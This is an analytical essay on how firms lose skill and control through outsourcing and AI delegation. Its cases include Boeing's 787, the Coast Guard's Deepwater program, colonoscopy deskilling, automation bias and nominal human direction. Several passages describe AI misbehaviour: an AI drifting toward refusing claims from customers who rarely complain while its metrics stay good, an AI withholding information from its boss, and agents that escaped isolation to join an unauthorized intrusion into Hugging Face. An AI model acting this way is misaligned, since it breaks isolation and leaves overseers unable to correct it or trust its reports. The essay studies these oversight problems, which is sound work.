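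Not everyone accepted that American companies were hollowing out. The economist Murray Weidenbaum published *The Myth of the Hollowed-Out Corporation* in 1990. Cohen's rule is also too strong, since a restaurant can tell good bread from bad by tasting it, without owning a bakery. A buyer is in more trouble when faults take years to appear, or when only someone who has done the work can see them.

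### Why the next contract is harder to refuse

In their 1990 *Harvard Business Review* article "The Core Competence of the Corporation", C. K. Prahalad and Gary Hamel argued that a company's lead over its rivals rests on skills its people build together over many years. Outsourcing can produce a competitive product quickly but does little to build those skills. They contrasted Honda, which guarded its knowledge of engines, with Chrysler, which treated engines as one more component and went from buying 252,000 from outside in 1985 to 382,000 in 1987.

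Sensible managers can let this happen because they decide one contract at a time. In *Outsourcing and industrial decline*, Bettis, Bradley and Hamel (1992) warned that each step may be reasonable on its own even though the steps together leave the company unable to compete.

Suppose the claims firm's handlers settle 300,000 claims a year for broken car windows, at a cost of $20 each. A contractor offers to do the work for $15. That saves $1.5 million a year, so the firm signs and lets 100 handlers go. Five years later the contractor asks for $23, which is more than the firm paid before outsourcing. The firm could still do the work for $20, but it would first have to spend $5 million hiring and training 100 new handlers. It renews for three years instead, because that costs only $2.7 million more than settling the claims in-house.

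Both decisions were correct given the figures available. But the firm now has nobody who knows what a car window should cost, so it can't tell whether the contractor is overpaying repair shops. The managers who might object if the contractor next offers to take over dented doors have probably left too.

### Boeing's 787

Boeing launched the 787 airliner in 2004 with far more outsourcing than it had used before. In a 2009 case study, Christopher Tang and Joshua Zimmerman put the outsourced share at about 70%, compared with 35% to 50% for the 737. Boeing had usually given suppliers detailed designs to build from. On the 787, about 50 main suppliers designed and built whole sections and paid part of the development costs. Mitsubishi made the wings, and Alenia and Vought made large parts of the fuselage. Boeing hoped to cut development from six years and $10 billion to four years and $6 billion,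 and to assemble each aircraft in as little as three days.

The main suppliers hired their own suppliers, whose work Boeing could not easily see. Boeing tracked progress through a shared online system, but some of the smaller firms did not enter accurate or timely information. The first 787 Boeing showed to the public, in July 2007, was largely a shell with temporary fasteners. Sections had reached the factory without wiring and other parts, and with poor records of the remaining work.

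The aircraft first flew in December 2009, more than two years late, and the first customer received one in September 2011, more than three years late. The *Seattle Times* estimated at the time that the program had cost over $32 billion. In 2013 regulators grounded the fleet for about three months after two batteries overheated. Boeing had hired the French company Thales to supply the electrical system, which had hired the Japanese company GS Yuasa to make the batteries. American accident investigators found weak oversight at every level, including the government's oversight of Boeing.

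Boeing regained control partly by taking work back. It sent engineers to its suppliers and opened a center that monitored production around the clock. In 2009 it bought Vought's 787 factory in South Carolina for about $1 billion, including advances to Vought that it wrote off, and took full ownership of the plant next door that joined fuselage sections. It later chose to make the wings of its next large airliner, the 777X, in-house. In December 2025 it bought back most of Spirit AeroSystems, a former Boeing operation that makes the 787's nose section, mainly because of quality problems on the 737.

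New composite materials, a shortage of fasteners, and an eight-week machinists' strike in 2008 also contributed to the 787's delays. Boeing had lost track of the work but kept much of the skill, which is why it had engineers to send. Recovery still took years, and it would have been much harder for a company that had also lost the skill.

### The Coast Guard's Deepwater program

Researchers in public administration, notably Brinton Milward and Keith Provan, use the term "hollow state" for a government that pays for services but relies on other organizations to deliver them. The US Coast Guard contracted out much of the oversight as well. In 2002 it hired a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman to modernize its ships, aircraft and communications, at an expected cost of $17 billion. The joint venture helped decide what the Coast Guard needed, chose the subcontractors and managed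 their work. In their book about the program, Trevor Brown, Matthew Potoski and David Van Slyke treat it as an example of how hard it is to buy something the buyer cannot fully specify in advance.

One early project lengthened eight patrol boats from 110 feet to 123. Their hulls buckled, and in November 2006 the Coast Guard withdrew all eight, after spending nearly $100 million on them. The Coast Guard still had some expertise of its own. Its engineers had warned about the structure of a larger ship in the same program, but a government inspector general found that the contract had in effect given the contractor authority over such decisions. In 2007 the Coast Guard took over management of the program, and its commandant admitted that it had relied too much on contractors to do the government's work.

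Boeing lost control of the 787 because it often didn't know what its suppliers were doing, even though it could overrule them. The Coast Guard's problem with the patrol boats was different, since some of its engineers knew what was wrong but had no power to overrule the contractor.

### Companies that know more than they make

Many companies outsource for decades without losing control. In a 2001 article subtitled "Why Do Firms Know More Than They Make?", Stefano Brusoni, Andrea Prencipe and Keith Pavitt studied how aircraft engine makers bought control systems. The engine makers relied on suppliers for much of the detailed design and manufacture but kept their own specialists in the technology. They needed them because the parts of an engine improve at different speeds, and a change in one can affect the others in ways that contracts don't cover. When digital controls replaced mechanical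 ones, a company with its own specialists could work out how the change affected the whole engine.

Toyota kept its knowledge in a similar way. It bought most of its electronics from Denso, but in 1989 it opened its own electronics plant, partly so that its engineers would learn enough to judge Denso's products. Apple has relied on contractors to assemble its products since the 2000s, but it designs its main chips and sends engineers into the factories to work out how to make each new product.

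These examples show that companies that outsource don't have to lose the skill, but these companies are unusually rich and skilled, so their success doesn't prove that outsourcing is safe for everyone. If the claims firm had kept a tenth of its window claims in-house, it would have given up only a tenth of the savings, or $150,000 a year. Ten experienced handlers could then have checked the contractor's prices and trained new staff when the contract came up for renewal. But those ten handlers would look like an easy saving at every budget review.

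### Do experts lose skill when they use AI?

A company can also lose skill without anyone leaving, if its staff stop practicing. The best-known field study of this looked at colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) followed 19 doctors at four Polish centers who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centers introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and afterwards they used it on some days but not others.

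The researchers compared 795 examinations from roughly the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The study had no control group of doctors who never got the AI, so something else that changed that winter could explain the result. Poland suspended its screening program in January 2022, and the centers did nearly twice as many examinations in the second period, on a somewhat different mix of patients. The average number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly, and the number of advanced ones hardly changed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

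Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI. The difference was not statistically significant after adjustment, but it suggests that the patients or the workload may have changed along with the doctors.

In a letter with the same title as the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed that doctors redirect their attention to other parts of the examination when a tool reliably does one part. They also recommended regular practice with the AI switched off. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

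A larger Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more. Among the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before, 26.7% with the AI and 27.2% after. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, then returned to about their original level without it, after adjustment for differences between patients.

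Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary, because researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work while the doctors were still using AI on other days. Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never came to rely on the AI, since it didn't help them. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the effects of an AI that is much better than its users. After reviewing the medical evidence in *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) concluded that it does not establish how large the harm from relying on AI is or how long it lasts.

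### Learning with AI

The evidence of harm is stronger for people who are still learning. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some participants an AI assistant while they solved fraction problems, then removed it without warning. In the better controlled of two such experiments, with 585 people, those who were given the AI solved 71% of the final problems, while the others solved 77%. People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the gap between these last two groups may partly reflect existing differences between them. The sessions also lasted only about 15 minutes, so the results may not show what happens over years at a job.

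Judy Shen and Alex Tamkin tested 52 mostly junior software developers who had to learn an unfamiliar programming library. According to Anthropic, which published the study, developers with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill people need most when reviewing AI-written code. The assistant did not save a statistically significant amount of time.

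AI can also teach. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people. Access to an AI assistant raised their scores on a later test taken without it by 0.27 standard deviations, a modest gain that mostly lasted for at least a week. The gains were concentrated among people who had used the assistant to explain ideas. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, a study of only six doctors, that those who trained with AI later performed better on quality measures.

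An employer may struggle to tell which kind of learning is taking place. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found in a puzzle experiment that people's scores while using AI overstated how well they did afterwards without it. A trainee at the claims firm could have excellent results for two years and still be unable to settle a difficult claim alone. Experienced staff may notice the problem late, because trainees stop coming to them with questions. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), a survey of 132 engineers and researchers with follow-up interviews, reported that Claude had become the first stop for questions that once went to colleagues. It also reported that some staff worried about becoming less able to supervise Claude's work.

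Taken together, the studies give more reason to worry about the next generation of supervisors than about the current one.

### How AI differs from a supplier

A firm that delegates to AI goes through much the same steps as one that outsources. Each handover saves money, the people who knew the work leave or stop practicing, and the firm comes to depend on the few developers that make the leading models. But AI differs from a supplier in ways that could make the loss of control milder or worse.

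A supplier works for its own owners, so it wants a higher price and may one day compete with the buyer. An AI agent has no such owners, but its developer does, and the developer can raise prices, change the model or withdraw it. A supplier can also lose money when a project goes badly. Many of Boeing's partners weren't paid until Boeing delivered aircraft, so the delays hurt them too. An agent loses nothing when it fails, and developers' standard terms usually limit how much the developer will pay for the agent's mistakes.

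AI can also take over the monitoring. Software that read every inspection record each night might have warned Boeing about missing parts months earlier, if the suppliers' records were accurate. But companies that outsource production usually keep some people to manage the supplier, and those people can step in when something goes wrong. A firm that gives AI both the work and the checking has less reason to keep anyone like the engineers Boeing sent out.

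Replacing an AI may be much easier than replacing a supplier. Boeing could not have moved wing production to another company within a year, because the new supplier would have needed a factory, tools and trained workers. The claims firm could test a rival developer's model on 10,000 old claims over a weekend. Transferring its instructions and reconnecting its other software would take longer, but the threat of switching would still limit what the current developer could charge.

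The weekend test works only if the firm knows the right answers. If AI settled the old claims too, the test mainly shows which rival's answers are closest to the current model's, and someone still has to decide which answer is right when they differ. The option to switch therefore protects the firm better against high prices than against losing the ability to judge claims.

The firm could keep a supply of trustworthy answers by having people settle 1,000 new claims a year without seeing the AI's decisions. At $20 a claim, this would cost $20,000 a year. Directing the work takes more than being able to judge it, but that ability is cheap to maintain while the firm still employs people who know how to settle a claim.

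## When human direction becomes nominal

The claims firm could keep people who know how to settle claims and still lose control over how AI settles them. Its board and chief executive would still approve plans, budgets and large payments, but they would approve nearly everything the AI proposed because they knew too little to propose anything better. This is nominal direction, in which people keep formal authority over an organization but no longer determine what it does. This can happen without any change to the law, the contracts or the organization chart.

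### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models how direction becomes nominal in human organizations. A principal, such as a chief executive, and an agent, such as a division manager, have to choose one of several projects. The principal has formal authority and can always overrule the agent. At first, neither knows what any project is worth. At least one would be very bad for the principal, so a principal who has learned nothing will not pick one at random.

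Both then study the projects. The principal learns what they are worth with probability *E*, and the agent does so with probability *e*. A principal who has learned this chooses the best project, worth *B*. If only the agent has learned it, the agent recommends the project it likes best, and the principal accepts for fear of choosing a worse one. That project is worth *αB* to the principal on average, where *α* measures how far their interests agree, up to a maximum of 1. If neither has learned anything, they do nothing. Leaving out the cost of studying the projects, the principal's expected benefit is

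*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*.

The agent in effect decides a share (1 − *E*)*e* of cases. If *e* is 0.9, a chief executive who is well informed about 60% of decisions leaves 36% to the agent. If that 60% falls to 5%, the agent decides 85.5%, even though no rule has changed and the chief executive signs the same documents as before.

Aghion and Tirole show that bosses lose real authority when they have too many subordinates or too little time. For example, company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to approve it. AI agents could make both problems worse, since one manager may have hundreds of agents and they can finish a proposal in minutes.

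In the model, a subordinate whose interests differ enough from the boss's does better by withholding information that would help the boss investigate. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) suggests that a strategic AI could have a similar incentive. But an AI can gain real authority without hiding anything. According to *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), it can do so by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even if managers still give final approval.

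### When it pays to approve without looking

Leaving decisions to the agent can still serve the principal well. With *e* at 0.9, the benefit depends heavily on *α*:

| Agreement of interests (*α*) | Benefit if *E* is 60% | Benefit if *E* is 5% | Gain from being better informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 94% of *B* | 86% of *B* | 8% of *B* |
| 0.5 | 78% of *B* | 48% of *B* | 30% of *B* |
| 0.2 | 67% of *B* | 22% of *B* | 45% of *B* |

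In the top row, the chief executive's time may well be worth more than the 8%, so approving without looking is sensible. Aghion and Tirole add that a boss who interferes less gives subordinates more reason to investigate, because they can expect the boss to adopt their proposals. This benefit is probably smaller with AI, which will usually do the research if someone tells it to.

The principal in the model knows *α*, but a real chief executive has to estimate it. Suppose the claims firm judges its AI on costs and complaints, and the AI starts refusing claims from customers who rarely complain. Costs and complaints both stay low while the AI's interests move away from the firm's. A chief executive who stopped reading claims when *α* was 0.95 could not easily tell that it had fallen to 0.5.

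### How many decisions people can review

Suppose the claims firm has replaced its 1,000 handlers with 1,000 agents, and each makes 50 consequential decisions a day, such as whether to accept a photograph as evidence or how much to offer. Together they make 50,000 decisions a day, or about four for each of the firm's 12,000 daily claims. If a check takes three minutes, one person can do 160 in eight hours. Reviewing every decision would take 313 people, and ten people could review only 3.2% of them.

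The firm could afford 313 reviewers. At a handler's salary of $60,000, they would cost about $19 million a year, less than a third of what the handlers cost. But if the agents made ten times as many decisions, the firm would need 3,125 reviewers, more than three times its original number of handlers. This is why Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that people's capacity to verify work becomes the scarce resource once agents can do the work cheaply.

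The firm might instead check a random sample. If 2% of decisions are wrong, ten reviewers will find about 32 of the 1,000 errors each day, enough to estimate the error rate. A sample is much worse at catching rare disasters. If five decisions a day are disastrous, the day's sample has only a 15% chance of including one. Over 20 working days the chance rises to 96%, but by then the firm has made 100 such decisions. Sampling therefore works best for errors that are common and reversible. It also depends on reviewers being able to recognize an error from a single case, and a single case won't show that the AI is refusing too many claims from one neighborhood.

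Another option is escalation, in which agents refer difficult decisions to people. If each decision takes 24 minutes, ten people can handle 200 a day, or 0.4% of the total, so the agents have to choose well. An agent that is wrong but confident will not ask for help. The results in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) are somewhat encouraging. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But Anthropic cautions that it may not be stopping at the right moments.

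AI reviewers could check all 50,000 decisions, but if they misread the firm's policy in the same way as the agents, they would miss most of the resulting errors. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed software developers and did not find support for the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of reviewing large amounts of code. However, the teams with the most code to review may also be the first to adopt AI reviewers, which would make the tools look less helpful than they are.

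### Experiments on automation bias

These calculations assume that a three-minute check gets three minutes of real attention. Research on automation bias gives reason to doubt this. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error: people follow a machine's wrong advice, and they miss problems it did not point out.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave reasoning questions to 1,372 people across three experiments. Some could consult an AI chatbot that the researchers had secretly set up to be right on some questions and wrong on others. In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong. People who used it also became more confident, even after errors. In a later experiment, paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback did not remove the effect.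 The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes another experiment, in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work.

Expertise helps people resist wrong AI advice, but it does not always protect them. In a mammography experiment that Sánchez reviews, inexperienced radiologists were right 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Wrong advice had a much smaller effect in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where medical experts estimated the proportion of tumor cells in tissue samples. The experts abandoned a correct judgment after wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, and corrected a mistaken one after right advice in 29. Time pressure did not make people give in to wrong advice more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

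People can also trust AI too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that both a sample from the US Military Academy at West Point and members of the public rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence was weakest for experts doing tasks from their own jobs, and several of the studies that found a bias used paid online workers who had little reason to be careful. AI advice can improve results overall. In a Swedish screening trial that Sánchez describes, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and their reading workload fell by 44%.

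Automation bias therefore depends a good deal on the job. The firm's ten reviewers would be most at risk if they had never settled a claim and had to get through 160 checks a day. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*, but deciding a whole claim this way would take a reviewer 40 minutes, as long as settling it by hand.

### How users supervise coding agents

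People change how they supervise AI agents as they gain experience, according to Anthropic's study of deployed agents. New users of Claude Code let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it for 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic's explanation is that they stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble. That is plausible, although a sixth of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study also found less human involvement in harder work. Among customers who build their own agents on Claude, it was visible in some form for 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones.

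When people do have to approve each action, they rarely refuse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. That would be fine if nearly all the requests were safe. To test whether people catch dangerous ones, the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

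The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic was also promoting the automated check when it published the results. The real refusal rate may well be higher. Still, the decline in refusals over a session is a bad sign for the claims firm, whose reviewers would reach their fiftieth decision after two and a half hours.

Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, a far higher rate than for single actions. People seem to use their judgment more when they review a whole plan. A firm might therefore keep more control by asking its managers to review a few plans carefully than to approve thousands of steps, as long as someone checks that the agents follow the plans.

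Reviewers of finished code also divide their attention unevenly. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month while approvals without comment roughly doubled. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research in which many AI-written changes received no review, and a study in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code.

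### Four conditions for real direction

A high approval rate does not prove that direction is nominal, because a board may approve every proposal simply because every proposal is good. Counting refusals is not much better. Aghion and Tirole point out that subordinates who expect a refusal may never make the proposal. What matters is whether people could have reached a different decision and had the firm carry it out, and for that they need four things:

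- **Independent information:** they can learn what is happening from sources that the AI neither writes nor selects, such as customers or original claims files.
- **Time to judge:** they can consider a decision before it takes effect or becomes too expensive to reverse.
- **Competence to judge:** they can tell a good decision from a bad one without asking the same AI.
- **A workable alternative:** if they refuse what the AI proposes, the firm can do something else at a cost it can bear.

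Information, time and competence determine *E* in Aghion and Tirole's model, but being well informed is useful only if there is a workable alternative. Aghion and Tirole also consider a boss who lets the agent act first and can reverse the decision later at a cost. The boss overrules the agent only if the bad decision would cost more than the reversal. If the AI's strategy will earn the claims firm $3 million less than the board's own, but changing course would cost $5 million, even a well-informed board will leave the AI's strategy in place. As changing course becomes more expensive, the board has to accept more of the AI's decisions.

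Competence is the hardest of the four to observe, because people can sign off on work they don't understand. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam saying that researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research done by models. It proposes that independent auditors select pieces of work and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI's help. If they can't, the company would have to pause any release that depends on the work. The claims firm could examine its supervisors in the same way.

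### Which condition fails at each stage

| Stage | Condition most at risk | What happens in the claims firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI as a tool | Time | A higher daily quota leaves handlers no time to compare the AI's summary with the medical report |
| 2. AI does frontline jobs | Time, then competence | Ten people review 3.2% of decisions, and later reviewers have never settled a claim |
| 3. AI coordinates the work | Independent information | The chief executive hears about delays and complaints from the system responsible for them |
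| 4. AI makes executive decisions | Competence and a workable alternative | The board has no employee who could write a different strategy or run the firm |
| 5. AI-run organization | All four | Owners can close the firm but have little means of steering it |

At the first stage, the handler has the original documents and can ignore the AI without losing much. At the second, people have stopped checking most individual decisions, but they can still direct the firm. The directors choose which kinds of insurance work to take on and how generous to be, and they hear from supervisors who read some claims. Competence weakens more slowly, as experienced staff leave or stop practicing.

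At the third stage, the chief executive may have plenty of time and 30 years' experience, but still relies on the AI's account of events. Only a firm with human frontline workers, such as Uber's drivers, still has people who can give a second account.

At the fourth stage, the board has to judge strategy at occasional meetings, and if it gives those up, it loses its last regular chance to object. By the fifth, the owners' surest power is to shut the firm down. Doing so could stop a disaster, but it is too drastic a way to get the firm to treat its claimants better.

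### Where the threshold lies

Human direction most plausibly becomes nominal when a firm loses its middle managers, because executives then lose many of their independent sources of information. They may not notice, since the AI's summaries arrive faster and read better than the managers' reports did. A firm can replace some of these sources, for example by paying ten people to read original files, phone customers and report directly to the chief executive.

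A chief executive's judgment can stop mattering long before AI replaces them, so the replacement may be a poor threshold for when human direction becomes nominal, even though a person formally sets the strategy until then. A chief executive who chooses among three plans that the AI wrote, using figures that the AI selected, may have very little real authority. Replacing that person with AI would then change less than it appeared to.

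A firm can lose the ability to switch back to human staff, the third possibility, and still direct its AI, just as firms direct many other things they can't do without. A large bank could hardly return to paper ledgers, yet its executives decide whom it lends to. The claims firm doesn't need 1,000 handlers in reserve as long as its board can order the AI to be more generous, check in original files that it has obeyed, and replace it with another developer's model if it hasn't. Direction becomes nominal only if the board can't do these things either.

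In a firm that has already automated its frontline, human direction therefore most likely becomes nominal when the firm loses its middle managers. The cost of switching then determines whether people can recover control. These conclusions rest more on reasoning than on evidence, because very few firms have moved beyond the second stage.

To test its own position, a firm could slip 100 wrong settlements into the reviewers' queue, much as Anthropic did with dangerous commands, and count how many the reviewers catch. It could also adopt a modest policy that the AI had advised against, then check its own sample of claims to see whether the agents follow it.

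### Did owners ever direct large companies?

One objection is that the owners of large companies gave up directing them long ago. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means argued that big American companies had split property into "nominal ownership and the power formerly joined to it". Means (1931), in *The Separation of Ownership and Control*, had already distinguished an owner's interest in a business from power over it, using the example of a child who owns a business but has almost no say in it. If shareholders have had similarly little power for a century, AI executives might change little for them.

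Berle and Means somewhat overstated how far managers controlled large companies at the time. Cheffins (2018), in *The Rise and Fall (?) of the Berle-Means Corporation*, notes that they classed only 88 of the 200 largest companies as controlled by management, and had direct evidence for just 21. A government study using better data from 1939 put the number without a controlling owner at 61. But by the 1950s, control by management had become normal. Institutional investors now own most shares and could in theory act together against executives, but Cheffins finds that they are still mostly passive, and that the growth of index funds encourages this.

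However, the power that shareholders lost went to other people. Executives had the information, time and competence to direct the company, and they had careers and reputations to protect. Owners could also take power back at a cost, and Aghion and Tirole give takeovers and shareholder votes against management as examples. A new management team would still have thousands of employees who knew the business. An AI-run organization would have no such employees, so owners who dismissed its AI executive would probably have to replace it with another AI.

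The history of shareholding helps set a reasonable standard. Most owners of a large company have never needed to help direct it, as long as somebody was able to direct it. A claims firm run almost entirely by AI could still be under real human direction if a chief executive and a staff of 20 met all four conditions.

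## How fast competition could push firms through the stages

A chief executive with a staff of 20 might be enough to keep the claims firm under human direction, but a competitor could save a little money by doing without them. At $100,000 each, 20 people cost $2 million a year, or about 67 cents for each of the firm's three million claims, while the 1,000 handlers cost $20 a claim. Competition on cost therefore puts much more pressure on frontline jobs than on the few people who direct the firm. Those few are at greater risk if they slow the firm down, for example by taking two weeks to approve a price change that a competitor's AI makes overnight.

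### A small model of market share

Suppose that an industry has some automated firms and some ordinary ones, and that the automated firms have a share *s* of the market. In a simple model of competition, the share grows at the rate

*s*(1 − *s*)Δ,

where Δ is the difference between the annual growth rates of the two types of firm. Growth is slow at first because there are few automated firms, and slow at the end because they have few customers left to win. Each year, the ratio of the automated firms' sales to everyone else's grows by a factor of about 1.2 if Δ is 0.2 and 2.7 if Δ is 1.

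| Δ per year | Time from 0.1% to 5% of the market | Time from 5% to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 years | 29 years |
| 0.5 | 8 years | 12 years |
| 1 | 4 years | 6 years |

These figures are an illustration, not a forecast. Nobody has measured Δ for AI-run firms, and it probably wouldn't stay constant. It could rise as AI improves, or fall once the only customers left are those who want to deal with people. Δ also depends on how easily customers can switch. If the claims firm's clients sign three-year contracts, only about a third can leave in any one year, however cheap the competition is. But ordinary firms can also automate, which raises *s* without any customer switching.

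### Competence and coordination

An automated firm grows faster only if it does something better or more cheaply than its competitors. *Organizing Intelligence*, a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), distinguishes two abilities that matter for this. Competence is how well a worker, human or AI, does tasks such as coding and writing. Coordination is how well workers combine their efforts as the firm grows.

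Greater competence raises output per worker by the same proportion in small and large firms, so it doesn't change the best size for a firm. Better coordination does. In the paper's worked example, a growing firm gains from dividing up the work but loses time and attention to keeping everyone informed. If *y* is the workers' average coordination, output per worker is highest when the number of workers is

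1.75/(1 − *y*) − 1.

The best size is 6 workers when *y* is 0.75, 16.5 when it is 0.9, and 174 when it is 0.99. Once *y* reaches 1, there is no best size, because a larger firm always produces more per worker. Imas and colleagues call their formula "a little 'ad hoc'", and they chose the 1.75 for the example.

The example also suggests why AI can outperform individual people without outperforming their employers. It measures competence with the harmonic mean, an average that low scores pull down sharply. A coder who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing has a competence of 1.8, and so does a writer with the opposite scores. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 on both tasks and has a competence of 5. An AI that scores 3 on both tasks has a competence of 3, which is higher than any of these individuals' but lower than the team's.

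Whether managers gain or lose depends on which of AI's abilities improves. The example includes two human coordinators who are bad at coding and writing but make everyone around them more productive. If AI becomes superhuman at tasks but stays mediocre at coordination, the coordinators earn more than the human specialists, though both earn less than they did before AI. If AI's coordination ability rises above 1 while its task skills stay modest, some coordinators lose their jobs but all the specialists keep theirs. In the claims firm, better task skills would threaten handlers, and better coordination would threaten supervisors and directors.

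### Gradual and sudden displacement

Imas and colleagues find that employment can change gradually or suddenly, depending on whether people and AI work in the same firms. In one version of the example they do, and AI's coordination stays slightly below that of the human coordinators. As AI's task scores rise from 3 to 3.4, a mixed firm reduces its specialists smoothly from about 4.6 to none. (The example allows fractions of a worker.)

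In the other version, people and AI end up in separate firms. AI's task scores stay at 4 while its coordination improves, and at first all 12 specialists keep their jobs. When coordination reaches about 0.85, AI-only firms become cheaper than human-only firms that pay the lowest wage people will accept. The human-only firms then disappear, and all 12 specialists lose their jobs. An industry could also go through both patterns, with a slow decline in jobs followed by a sudden drop.

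"Sudden" here means that a small improvement in AI has a large effect, not that the effect is quick. The model compares markets after firms and customers have finished adjusting, so it doesn't show how long the adjustment takes. If AI-only insurers became slightly cheaper, they would still have to win customers, and with a Δ of 0.2 that would take decades.

The results rest on strong assumptions: firms can rent any number of identical AI copies at a fixed price, the supply of people is limited, competition leaves no firm with excess profits, and reorganizing costs nothing. Imas and colleagues warn repeatedly that their scenarios are "not empirical forecasts". They expect that regulation, competition among AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts would probably stop one giant firm from taking over a market in practice.

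AI coordination still seems well below the threshold. The paper cites an estimate that doubling the number of agents on a task raises output by only about 40% to 60%, although this ignores the value of finishing sooner. Agents can also coordinate on the wrong things. During cybersecurity tests in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other improvised a message board, and 700 of them took part in an unauthorized intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face.

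If AI is competent but coordinates poorly, the model predicts that firms will shrink and that who works in them will change, which roughly fits the evidence on start-ups and junior hiring. Imas and colleagues report that disruption is clearest on freelance platforms, where people mostly work alone and coordination matters least. The number of jobs and freelancers' earnings both fell there after generative AI arrived.

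### How fast firms are adopting AI

AI's abilities have improved faster than firms have changed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which AI systems must reproduce published research results from the original code and data. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had largely mastered the test 15 months later.

Official surveys show slower growth in business use. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI grew by 68% in the year to September 2025. In the market share model, this corresponds to a Δ of about 0.55, which would take AI use from 5% of firms to 95% in about 11 years. The more recent figure of 17% to 20% isn't comparable with the earlier ones because in November 2025 the Census Bureau broadened its question from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any business function (Federal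 Reserve, 2026).

Firms expect moderate growth in AI use. Between 20% and 23% told the U.S. Census Bureau that they expected to be using AI within six months. Earlier expectations were fairly accurate. In early 2025, about 9% of firms planned to use AI, and roughly that many were using it by the end of June.

Surveys of executives show much more use of AI but very little effect. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. 69% of firms were using AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Over the next three years, executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%, a loss of about eight jobs at the claims firm. Employees expected a small rise in employment.

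These surveys count a firm as a user whether its staff draft emails with a chatbot or its agents run a department, so they are weak evidence of how far firms have moved through the stages. Figures on agents are more informative. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 31% of respondents at large organizations were scaling up coding agents. Across organizations of all sizes, 32% had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves. But many firms that use agents in live systems still want a person to approve changes. Plumb adds that firms became more cautious over the summer about letting agents make changes without approval, while still investing in tools to check agents' reliability.

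Spending on AI has grown faster than the number of users. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. Some of this money comes from consumers, but growth this fast suggests that existing users are giving AI much more work.

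### The fastest known case

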